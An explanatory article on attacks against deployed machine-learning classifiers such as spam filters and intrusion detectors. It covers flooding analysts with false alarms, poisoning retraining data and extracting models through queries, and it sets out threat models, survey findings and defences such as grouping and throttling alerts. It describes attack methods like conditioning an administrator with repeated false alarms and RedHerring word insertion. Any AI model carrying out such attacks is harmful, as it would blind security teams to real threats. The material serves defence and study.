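# Sabotage and espionage against machine-learning systems: flooding, corrupted retraining and model extraction, and how to defend against them

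## Deployed classifiers and three ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Detectors, such as spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detection systems, are classifiers that flag harmful inputs. Somebody usually gains when a detector fails. The most obvious attack is to slip a harmful input past it, but an attacker can also overwhelm its operators with false alarms (flooding), corrupt the examples it learns from (poisoning), or send it inputs to see how it classifies them (queries) until the answers are enough to rebuild it (model extraction).

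### Features, scores and thresholds

Before a spam filter classifies an email, software converts the email into features, which are measurable properties such as whether a given word occurs, how frequent it is compared with ordinary language, and how often each short run of characters appears. Other detectors use very different features. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an anomaly detector for the Abilene backbone network that had just 54 features, the traffic volumes on the network's links.

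SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter targeted in several early attack experiments, illustrates the remaining steps. During training, it gives every token (a word or similar string) a score between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated probability that a message containing it is spam. For a new message, it combines the token scores as if they were independent evidence, then compares the result with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure. Most deployed systems in effect use a single threshold *t* and flag input *x* if its score *s(x)* is at least *t*.

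The classifier can err by flagging a harmless input as harmful, which is a false positive, or by passing a harmful input as harmless, which is a false negative. Lowering *t* reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

The scores themselves come from labelled examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual training procedure as

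$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here Ω is the set of candidate classifiers, *y* is the label of training example *x*, and the loss ℓ is large when the classifier and the label disagree. The term ρ, weighted by λ, penalises complicated classifiers. The sum runs over the training examples, so anyone who can add examples has some influence over which classifier the procedure selects. The procedure also assumes stationarity, meaning that the inputs arriving after deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. Attackers can break that assumption by changing either the training data or the inputs the classifier later receives. Barreno and colleagues regard coping with such violations as the central problem of secure learning.

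### An invented mail filter

Suppose a company uses a classifier to filter its incoming mail. The company receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 950 of those and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones. All the figures for this filter are invented.

| Messages per day (invented) | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
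| Total | 1,949 | 998,051 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful, here 950 out of 1,949, or about 49%. The filter catches 95% of malicious mail and flags only one harmless message in a thousand, but harmless messages outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so it produces about as many false alerts as correct ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system, because the invented filter makes 1,049 errors a day, while a program that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 and catch no malicious mail.

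An attacker can make precision worse without touching the model, simply by sending more messages of the sort that it wrongly flags.

Employees report bad messages that reached their inboxes, and analysts review the quarantine and record what they find. The company uses these reports and findings as labels when it next retrains the filter. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way of getting true labels, for instance by careful hand labelling. That assumption is unreliable in a working company, partly because the old model affects which labels people supply. Huang and colleagues point out that SpamBayes users tend to notice spam among their normal mail and retrain the filter on it, but are less likely to notice legitimate mail in the spam folder.

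The invented company therefore has a fair chance of correcting the 50 missed messages but a poor chance of correcting the 999 wrongly flagged ones. If it also treats every uncontested flag as a confirmed attack, a day's quarantine yields up to 1,949 training examples labelled malicious, 999 of them wrongly, even before anyone attacks the classifier.

### Sorting the attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy with three axes, and four of its five authors developed it further in the 2010 paper. Later work on classifier security has largely kept their terms.

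The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack works only through the inputs that the trained classifier receives. The 2010 paper defines this distinction precisely by treating an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*. In the exploratory version, the attacker then chooses a procedure *A*<sub>E</sub>, which determines the inputs that the trained classifier will face. In the causative version, the attacker also chooses *A*<sub>T</sub>, which shapes the training data and therefore the classifier. At the end, both sides add up the loss from the classifier's decisions on the inputs it faced.

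The other two axes describe which errors do the harm and how many inputs the attack concerns. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, so the harmful errors are false negatives. An availability attack makes the system unusable, and in the 2010 version it usually does so through false positives that block legitimate inputs. Under the looser 2006 definition, it causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively useless. Barreno and colleagues describe the last axis, specificity, as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class.

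These authors illustrate the scheme with spam. In a causative integrity attack, the spammer sends innocuous messages that share the vocabulary of a planned campaign, and hopes that the filter will learn to treat that vocabulary as harmless before the campaign starts. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, so that after retraining those words count against legitimate mail. Both attacks fail if the messages never enter the training set. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer disguises a message until it passes the filter. Researchers call this evasion, and it is the most studied attack. In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer sends a campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the resulting bounces, out-of-office replies and angry answers swamp the victim's inbox.

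Neither the 2006 nor the 2010 version covered attacks that steal information. In 2011, Huang and colleagues, including three of the original authors, added privacy as a third kind of violation, noting that the first version had not captured it. With that addition, the three attacks fit as follows.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Targeted form (invented filter) | Indiscriminate form (invented filter) |
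|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Exploratory | Availability | False alarms on one department's mail | False alarms across the company |
| Poisoning | Causative | Integrity or availability | Retrained filter passes one planned message, or blocks one supplier | Retrained filter passes many kinds of malicious mail, or blocks much ordinary mail |
| Model extraction | Exploratory | Privacy, broadly read | Copy of the filter's behaviour on one kind of message | Copy of the whole filter |

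Poisoning sits comfortably in its row. The other two need some explanation.

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier means. Almost any conventional denial-of-service attack counts as an exploratory availability attack anyway. But they were describing the literature of the time, and their definition centres on legitimate inputs that the classifier blocks. A detector whose alerts go to human analysts can also fail because the analysts run out of time or stop believing the alerts. The detector itself can fail before the analysts do, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that a stream of false positives may strain a detection system and reduce its availability. Flooding,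 as the term is used for the invented filter, covers both kinds of failure, along with inputs that merely take a lot of computation to process.

Extraction is harder to classify. The 2006 paper described exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information about the learner, by probing it or by offline analysis, but it had no category of violation for theft of the model itself. The privacy category of 2011 is mainly about people. Huang and colleagues have in mind an attacker who uses a filter's responses to infer confidential information used to train it. An attacker can copy a threshold or a set of token scores without learning anything about anyone. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, define the category more broadly, as obtaining confidential information from the classifier. Extraction fits that definition if the owner keeps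 the model confidential.

"Sabotage" and "espionage" are everyday words for goals, and they don't match the categories in this scheme. Towards Data Science's *How to attack Machine Learning (Evasion, Poisoning, Inference, Trojans, Backdoors)* divides attackers' goals into espionage, sabotage and fraud, and puts model extraction under espionage. Akamai's *The Most Common Cyber Attacks on Machine Learning Applications* also describes espionage as the theft of sensitive data or intellectual property. Usage of "sabotage" is less settled. The clearest example in the Towards Data Science article is adversarial reprogramming, in which an outsider makes someone else's image classifier do an unrelated job, such as counting squares. It seems more natural to use the word for attacks that damage the system's work. Flooding and poisoning are then sabotage, and extraction is espionage. Poisoning that lets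 a single fraudulent invoice through fits this division less well, because the filter still works well for everyone else and the motive is closer to fraud.

### How one attack prepares another

A defender who assigns the three attacks to separate teams will miss some of the danger, because an attacker can use the results of one attack to carry out the next.

In an extraction attack, an attacker sends inputs to a classifier, records its answers and trains a copy on them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) lists what the copy may then make possible, including the recovery of private training data and better-crafted deceptive inputs. The attacker can also try thousands of variants on the copy without leaving entries in the company's logs, as trying them on the real filter would. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that someone who has worked out a detector's decision boundary, the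 border between the inputs it flags and those it passes, can use it to pick harmful inputs that the detector will pass. The same person can instead alter normal inputs until the detector flags them, causing false alarms and so mounting an availability attack. As an early example of the first use, they cite John Graham-Cumming, who in 2004 described training a second spam filter on feedback from the one under attack, then using the second to find words that got spam past the original. They argue that using the boundary to cause false alarms is also possible, but do not report trying it.

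Using a copy to plan an attack may be difficult because the attacker searches among features but has to send emails. Huang and colleagues observe that some combinations of features may correspond to no real message, and that building a message with exactly the desired features is difficult even for someone who knows how messages are converted into features. Retraining can also make a copy out of date. But the attacker may not need much of a copy. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker can find low-cost evading inputs with a manageable number of queries and only partial knowledge of the boundary, for the broad family of classifiers whose boundary encloses a convex region on one side. Their result concerns harmful inputs that slip through, but a defender should not assume that inputs that cause false alarms are much harder to find. The absence of a faithful copy is therefore not proof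 of safety.

False alarms can also lead to mislabeled training data, whether or not the attacker planned it. Suppose that a flood fills the invented company's quarantine and the analysts, who have fallen behind, close the whole queue as harmless. Up to 950 malicious messages from an ordinary day's catch (an invented figure, like the rest) are then labeled harmless in the next retraining, along with whatever the flood contained. If the analysts instead confirm the whole queue as malicious, harmless mail is labeled malicious.

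Autograph generated rules for blocking computer worms in two stages. It identified machines that behaved as if infected, then derived rules from their traffic. Chung and Mok devised an attack on both stages, which Barreno and colleagues summarise. A machine under the attacker's control first scans the network to draw suspicion. It then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to a chosen service, so Autograph learns to block those requests. No worm is present, so the initial detection is a false alarm, and it matters only because Autograph learns from whatever it has flagged.

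Poisoning can lead to each of the other attacks. An attacker who controls some of the training examples may be able to make a system reveal information about the rest, so Huang and colleagues count privacy violations among the possible aims of causative attacks as well as exploratory ones. A corrupted filter also raises more false alarms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Users who keep losing legitimate mail are likely to switch such a filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through.

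## Finding out who can reach the inputs, labels and outputs

The results of one attack can help with the next, so a defender does better to start with the people who deal with the system than with a list of attacks. A threat model describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they know, what resources they have and what they want. For a classifier, access to inputs, labels and outputs matters most. Anyone who can submit inputs can try to flood the classifier, and anyone who can influence the labels used in retraining can try to poison it. Extracting the model usually requires access to both inputs and outputs.

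Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that a threat model must cover the attacker's view of every component of the system, not just the trained model. For a mail filter, these components include the software that unpacks messages, the quarantine and the job that assembles the training data. They also want researchers to state whether "access" means reading or changing something, and whether the attacker sees only a label or also a score.

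### The access table for the mail filter

Suppose the invented company buys labelled messages from a data supplier. It also sells access to its filter to a customer, who submits messages through a programming interface and gets back a label and a score. Every entry in the table is invented.

| Who | Inputs | Labels | Outputs | Knows | Can afford | May want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Any number of messages | None directly, but staff may label the messages later | Indirect signs, such as a reply | Little beyond how filters work in general | Cheap bulk mail | Delivery of fraud or advertising, or disruption |
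| User who reports spam | Ordinary mail | Reports on their own mail | The folder where their own mail lands | Which messages get through | A few minutes a day | A clean inbox; an intruder using the account may want a sender passed or blocked |
| Data supplier | Training examples only | Every label in its feed | None | Its own feed and roughly how the company uses it | Staff and data on a commercial scale | A renewed contract; a dishonest employee may want a blind spot |
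| Customer with interface access | 10,000 queries a day | None, unless the company retrains on the customer's corrections | A label and score for each query | The interface's documentation | One subscription, perhaps several | Correct answers, or a copy that saves the fee |
| Insider (an analyst) | Any message | Findings on quarantined mail | Scores, alerts and the length of the queue | Thresholds and retraining dates | Working hours, at the risk of dismissal | Less work, money or revenge |

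One attacker can fit several of these rows. An outside sender normally can't see the filter's decision, but if they take over an employee's mail account, they can send it a message, see which folder it goes to and then report it however they like.

It helps to quantify each party's access. Suppose that each monthly retraining uses 100,000 examples, of which the supplier provides 30,000 and user reports provide 1,500 (all invented figures). The supplier then controls 30% of the training data, and the users together control 1.5%. Even the smaller share matters, because Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of its training data. Their attacker also wrote the messages, however, which someone who only reports mail does not do. The customer's daily allowance adds up to 300,000 queries in a 30-day month.

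The entries marked "none" need the most checking. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners why they considered particular attacks irrelevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data. The invented company would be wrong to assume this, because its filter learns from mail that outsiders wrote. The insider row also has some support, since one respondent described a partner's employees who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

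### Checking the table against NIST and MITRE ATLAS

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *NIST AI 100-2*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, it considers six attacker capabilities: control over training data, labels, model parameters, inputs after deployment and source code, and the ability to send queries. Checking each row against all six is a quick way to find gaps. The invented table omits source code and model parameters. If the company adapted a model that somebody else had trained, the table also needs rows for that model's publisher and for the maintainers of the software libraries.

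NIST separates training data from labels, which helps distinguish an outside sender from a data supplier. An outside sender may write messages that end up in the training set but doesn't choose their labels. Poisoning under that restriction is called clean-label poisoning. The data supplier is in a much stronger position because it chooses both the messages and the labels.

NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, in the broad sense of privacy described earlier. The availability attacks it lists for predictive systems are energy-latency attacks, in which queries increase the computation a model needs, and forms of poisoning. NIST has no class for flooding analysts with false alarms until they are exhausted, so a company working from this list alone would miss that attack. NIST also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

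MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and includes mitigations and case studies. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. One tactic, AI Model Access, covers very different levels of access, such as querying a public interface and holding the model's weights (the numbers set in training). A defender can therefore take a row of the access table, such as the customer's, and look up the techniques open to someone in that position.

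The number of cases doesn't show how often attacks happen. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies for the September 2025 release, so the total has grown by over 70% in about a year. But MITRE (2026) also describes work to expand the catalogue's content, improve the way the community contributes and speed up reporting, so the growth may reflect better collection as well as more attacks. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable systems were not attacked, which nobody knows. Some techniques may never have been used by a criminal. MITRE now grades each technique by the evidence for its use, and "feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting.

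### What practitioners report

Surveys come closer to measuring frequency, since they also reach organisations that have had no trouble. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations with the people who built the models and those who handled security. Of the 25 organisations that answered the question satisfactorily, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28). Asked which single attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. All the published answers to this question add up to 29, for 28 organisations.

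Those answers concern what organisations feared, whereas Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners in their 2022 survey what had happened to them. Twenty-four (17.3%) had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, but only five described attacks on machine learning itself (three evasion, two poisoning). In two of the evasion cases, the respondents doubted that the evasion was deliberate. Of the other 19 replies, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches and four described conventional attacks. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a respondent mentioned users with no special access who tried out comments to learn what triggered the spam and abuse models, then shared their findings.

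In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 271 practitioners about access to their AI systems. They recruited the practitioners between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About a third (32.8%) let third parties submit queries and see the outputs, while a quarter (25.1%) gave third parties no access to data, queries, model or outputs. Another quarter left at least one of these questions blank.

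Training data looked better protected, as 71.6% of respondents said third parties could not access it. But at least 42% of those respondents (the sum of the bands in the paper) took some of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it before collection. Almost half of the whole sample (48.1%) also adapted third-party models, so the extra row suggested above would apply to many real companies.

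Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with what published attacks require, using an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. The attacks in 13 of those papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Fewer than 11% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. The invented supplier, with 30%, is therefore unusually dangerous.

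For model stealing, the attacks in 25 of 40 papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Over a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. The finding that researchers assume too many queries is little reassurance for a company with no limit. Judged by query count alone, the invented customer could send enough queries in a month for 30 of the 40 attacks.

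These figures are self-reported and describe 2023, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. More recent evidence is thinner. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. A sample of 12 volunteers is too small to tell us much about an industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a much broader World Economic Forum finding from 2025, that 37% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, but this doesn't measure how often models are attacked.

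### How strong an attacker to plan for

Many published attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change in each feature of an input would move the classifier's score. An attacker who has the gradient can pick the most effective changes, but computing it exactly requires the model's parameters, which an outside sender doesn't have. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers mostly use simpler methods and that research has concentrated on adversaries companies rarely meet. Of the 88 papers they reviewed from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% didn't mention economics.

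They argue in part that a deployed model is hard to reach. At Facebook, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers of spam defence. The first three check for automation, illegitimate access to accounts and behaviour unlike a normal user's. Repeated queries over a short period trigger the first layer, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them.

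Researchers also looked for sophisticated attacks in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages (imitations of real websites that steal passwords). In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and referred 9,174 to analysts because its classifications were uncertain. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. These mostly used simple tricks such as blurred or cropped logos and altered company names, and the researchers judged it unlikely that anyone had computed a gradient to make them.

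The objection that undetected attacks leave no record seems right to me for the phishing evidence, because the study began with pages the detector had classified with low certainty.

The sample would not include anyone who altered a page so well that the detector confidently passed it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't be certain, because it is extremely difficult to prove from a page alone how its maker designed it.

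The surveys have the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine-learning systems, so few of them would have had incidents to report. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks were, but had to discard the question because the answers clustered around the middle of the scale. Extraction is especially easy to miss because the filter keeps working normally while someone copies it.

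But this reply doesn't establish that sophisticated attacks are common, because records could be missing whether there were many hidden attacks or none. The dispute is also more about evasion than about flooding, corrupted retraining or model extraction. The reporting campaigns against Gmail's filter and the extraction campaigns of 2026, both covered later, used report buttons and query access and didn't require the model's parameters.

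Researchers were still repeating both positions in 2025 and 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It repeats the older observation without a new search for attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. If so, hiding the parameters slows an attack but doesn't prevent it, and limiting queries matters more than keeping the model secret.

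Apruzzese and colleagues propose settling such questions by cost. The defender roughly estimates how likely an attack is from what the attacker would spend and gain, then weighs the likely damage against the price of a countermeasure. Counting queries isn't enough to estimate the attacker's costs, because it leaves out the time people spend. In a 2021 contest to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but two people took 42 days, while a single contestant used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

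For the invented company, the likelihood will be the least certain number in the calculation, but the access table can reduce the guesswork. A customer who wants to copy the filter needs a subscription and some time, whereas an outside sender would first have to find a way to see the filter's answers. The company should therefore examine the customer's queries first. It should also record who sent each query and who supplied each label, so that it has some evidence for next year's estimate.

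## Keeping alerts usable when attackers flood a detector

Anyone who can send mail to the invented company can try to flood its filter. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes a "red herring" attack, in which the attacker sends so much nonsense data that the false alarms force the operator to turn the system off. *RADAMS* (2021) uses the term "informational denial of service" for floods aimed at human attention.

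The attacker first sends harmless messages that resemble malicious ones closely enough for the filter to flag them. Each one joins the analysts' queue and takes time to check. Once alerts arrive faster than the analysts can read them, the queue grows and real alerts sit unread. To stop the false alarms, managers may raise the threshold, add an exception for whatever keeps triggering alerts, or switch the detector off. Any of these can let malicious messages through.

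How much an unread alert matters depends on what the detector does besides alerting. A network intrusion detector that only reports leaves the intruder free to carry on. The invented filter holds flagged messages in quarantine, so a malicious message stays there even if nobody reads the alert. The company still loses the investigation, which might have shown who else the sender had written to, and employees wait longer for harmless mail. (Automatic blocking causes harm of its own, which the next section covers.)

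### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Detectors produce many false alarms even when nobody is attacking them, because harmful inputs are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how much this matters. Let *I* mean that an input is harmful and *A* that the detector raises an alert. Tests of a detector usually measure its detection rate, P(*A*|*I*), and its false-alarm rate, P(*A*|¬*I*). The analyst needs to know something else, the probability that an alert is real, which is the precision. Bayes' theorem connects them:

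$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. If harmful inputs are rare, P(¬*I*) is close to 1, so the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as P(*I*) for even half the alerts to be real.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The probability that a given record belongs to an intrusion, P(*I*), is then 0.00002. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. With a detection rate of 70%, precision would still be 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even perfect detection would give a precision of only about 2%. He concluded that the ability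 to suppress false alarms is the main limit on an intrusion detector's performance.

For the invented filter, P(*I*) is 0.001, the detection rate is 0.95 and the false-alarm rate is 0.001, which gives the 49% precision calculated earlier. Catching every malicious message would raise precision only to 50%.

Now suppose an attacker induces *F* extra alerts a day. The 950 real alerts are still there, so precision becomes

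$$\frac{950}{1{,}949 + F}$$

If an attacker induces 10,000 alerts a day (an invented figure, like all the filter's figures), the daily total rises from 1,949 to 11,949 and precision falls to about 8%. If every message in the flood triggers an alert, the attacker needs only 10,000 messages, which adds 1% to the company's incoming mail. The company could easily overlook that increase in mail, but not the increase in alerts. With ordinary harmless messages, the attacker would have to send ten million, because the filter flags only one in a thousand.

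Suppose the analysts can read 2,500 alerts a day. On a normal day they read all 1,949. During the flood, 11,949 alerts arrive each day, 950 of them real. If the analysts pick 2,500 at random, they can expect to read about 199 of the real alerts (2,500 × 950 / 11,949) and leave about 751 unread. The backlog grows by 9,449 alerts a day.

Raising the threshold can do more damage than the flood. Suppose a higher threshold would stop the flood from triggering alerts but reduce the number of malicious messages quarantined each day from 950 to 600. Employees would then receive 350 more malicious messages a day.

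### The floods of 2001

Researchers have demonstrated floods of this kind against network intrusion detectors that compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Anyone could read the signatures of Snort, a popular open-source detector, and produce harmless traffic that matched them. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (2001), Patton, Yurcik and Doss did this for almost every signature in Snort's rule files, triggering several hundred different alarms.

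They also warned that an attacker could hide a real intrusion among the false alarms, make an innocent party look like the source, or cast doubt on the detector's logs as evidence. In a slower attack, which they called conditioning, the attacker keeps triggering one alarm until the administrator has investigated it, found nothing and decided to ignore it. The attacker then carries out a real attack that sets off the same alarm.

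In March 2001 the press reported with some alarm on Stick, a tool that floods an intrusion detector with synthetic attack traffic to set off its alerts. Tedesco and Aickelin write in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that the FBI had warned about the tool before its release. Its author, Cortez (2001), wrote on a mailing list, in *Re: Stick DOS*, that a commercial sensor had turned itself off during testing and that he had sent the code to its vendor. A press report that security curmudgeon (2001) reposted in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'* adds that the vendor had produced two fixes. The report also called the tool's makers malicious, and security curmudgeon objected that they had shared it only with vendors. These accounts mostly describe tests, and Patton and colleagues found it difficult to say whether anyone was already exploiting the weakness. Mutz,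 Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) later called such programs "IDS stimulators".

Snort's developers responded by making false alarms harder to produce. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three opening messages before they send data. From version 1.8, Snort could ignore packets that didn't belong to an established connection. An attacker then had to send at least three packets instead of one and find a machine on the monitored network that would answer. Tedesco and Aickelin note that this can't cover everything, because some protocols have no connections to track and some real attacks fit into a single packet.

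### What researchers know about tired analysts

The arithmetic of alerts is much better established than how people react to them. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he drew on research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took it to suggest that most operators would have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The invented filter has already reached that point before anyone attacks it.

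Two decades later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) still found few published quantitative experiments on security analysts. It reports that intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95%, and cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business explanation, so better pattern matching alone would not have removed them.

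Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what people do to noisy detectors by examining nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule raises no alert, 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions were no less likely to last when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Among exclusions based on file paths, 64.1% depended on something that a program without special privileges could control, such as a filename.

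These are edits to a shared collection, and the study doesn't show that attackers caused the noise that prompted them. But it makes the conditioning attack of 2001 look more serious, because an exception added to quiet a flood will probably outlast the flood. The invented company should give every exception an owner, a recorded reason and an expiry date, and start its reviews with the exceptions that an outside sender could satisfy.

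### RedHerring: false alarms that discredit a detector

Attackers don't need a large flood if each false alarm makes the detector look unreliable. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studies systems in which a text classifier works alongside an attack detector, which checks whether somebody has altered the text to fool the classifier. A human moderator reviews the texts that the detector flags. RedHerring adds words to a text so that the detector raises an alarm, while the classifier still classifies the text correctly and the meaning stays the same for a human reader. The moderator then sees an alarm about an attack that doesn't seem to have achieved anything.

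Rusert tested this on four datasets (one of news articles, three of film reviews) with three attack detectors. The detectors' accuracy, averaged over the classifiers for each dataset, fell by 20 to 71 points. Both extremes came from the same set of long film reviews, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the detector. The classifiers' own accuracy stayed the same or rose. Shorter texts were generally more vulnerable, probably because one added word changes a larger share of a short text.

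The attacker in these experiments could query both programs and see their labels and confidence scores. The invented company's paying customer would have nearly the same access if the company also exposed an attack detector's output.

One could also argue that these alarms are correct, since somebody did alter the texts. Rusert counts them as errors because the tampering didn't change the classifier's answer. That seems reasonable for a moderator with a long queue, but a security team might well want to know that somebody was probing the system.

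Rusert also ran a small study in which three annotators saw 120 texts, each with the classifier's label and the attack detector's label, and judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority vote matched the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by a conventional attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. Agreement among the annotators was only fair (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

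The study measured disagreement about individual texts, and Rusert takes the low figure as evidence of distrust. The study did not follow moderators over time to see whether they began to ignore alarms or whether a company dropped its detector. Rusert gives those consequences as the reason for studying the attack but assumes they would occur, which is plausible given the older research on plant operators.

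Rusert proposes a confidence check that disregards the detector's alarm when the classifier is very sure of its answer, because conventional attacks tend to lower the classifier's confidence, whereas RedHerring leaves it high. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, one detector's average accuracy on altered news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%. Its accuracy on conventional attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%, so the company would miss more attacks in return for fewer false alarms. Rusert tested the check on texts that were not designed to evade it, so it is unclear how well it would work against an attacker who had adapted to it.

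Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts helped much less. Its accuracy against a fresh attack on short film reviews rose from 3–11% to 12–16%, depending on the classifier.

### Getting through the queue

The usual remedy for a flood is to group similar alerts. If the 10,000 induced alerts collapse into 50 groups and the other 1,949 alerts stay separate, the team has 1,999 items to read, which is within its capacity of 2,500. Grouping works because a flood made with little effort is repetitive, but it stops working when the attacker varies the messages. If the same flood formed 5,000 groups, the team would have 6,949 items to read, which is more than it can handle.

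Grouping can also hide a real attack. With 50 equal groups, each contains 200 messages. An analyst who reads five at random before closing a group has a 2.5% chance of finding a single malicious message in it. It is safer to group messages by what could do harm, such as the destination of a link or the exact contents of an attachment, than by general resemblance. A message with a new link then goes into a separate group even if its wording is identical to the others. Analysts should also be able to open a group and see every message in it.

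Per-source limits cap the number of alerts one sender can put in front of analysts. Tedesco and Aickelin tested a related idea, a limit for each type of alert, on recorded traffic containing a flood of 587,482 packets in 80 seconds. Their detector allowed one alert of the relevant type per second, plus a reserve of ten for short bursts, and discarded the rest. This cut the total from 300,299 alerts to 109. They measured alert volume and running time, but not how many real attacks the detector would still have reported. An alert for a real attack of the same type during the flood would probably have been discarded. They therefore also suggest compressing surplus alerts into a single entry with a count, which preserves the evidence.

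Suppose the invented filter allows 20 alerts per sender per day. That limit cuts a flood from ten senders to 200 alerts a day, but it doesn't reduce a flood from 1,000 senders who each send ten messages. If the company counts by mail provider instead, one abusive customer could use up the allowance for everyone else who uses that provider. The limit should apply only to places in the analysts' queue, and surplus messages should stay in quarantine.

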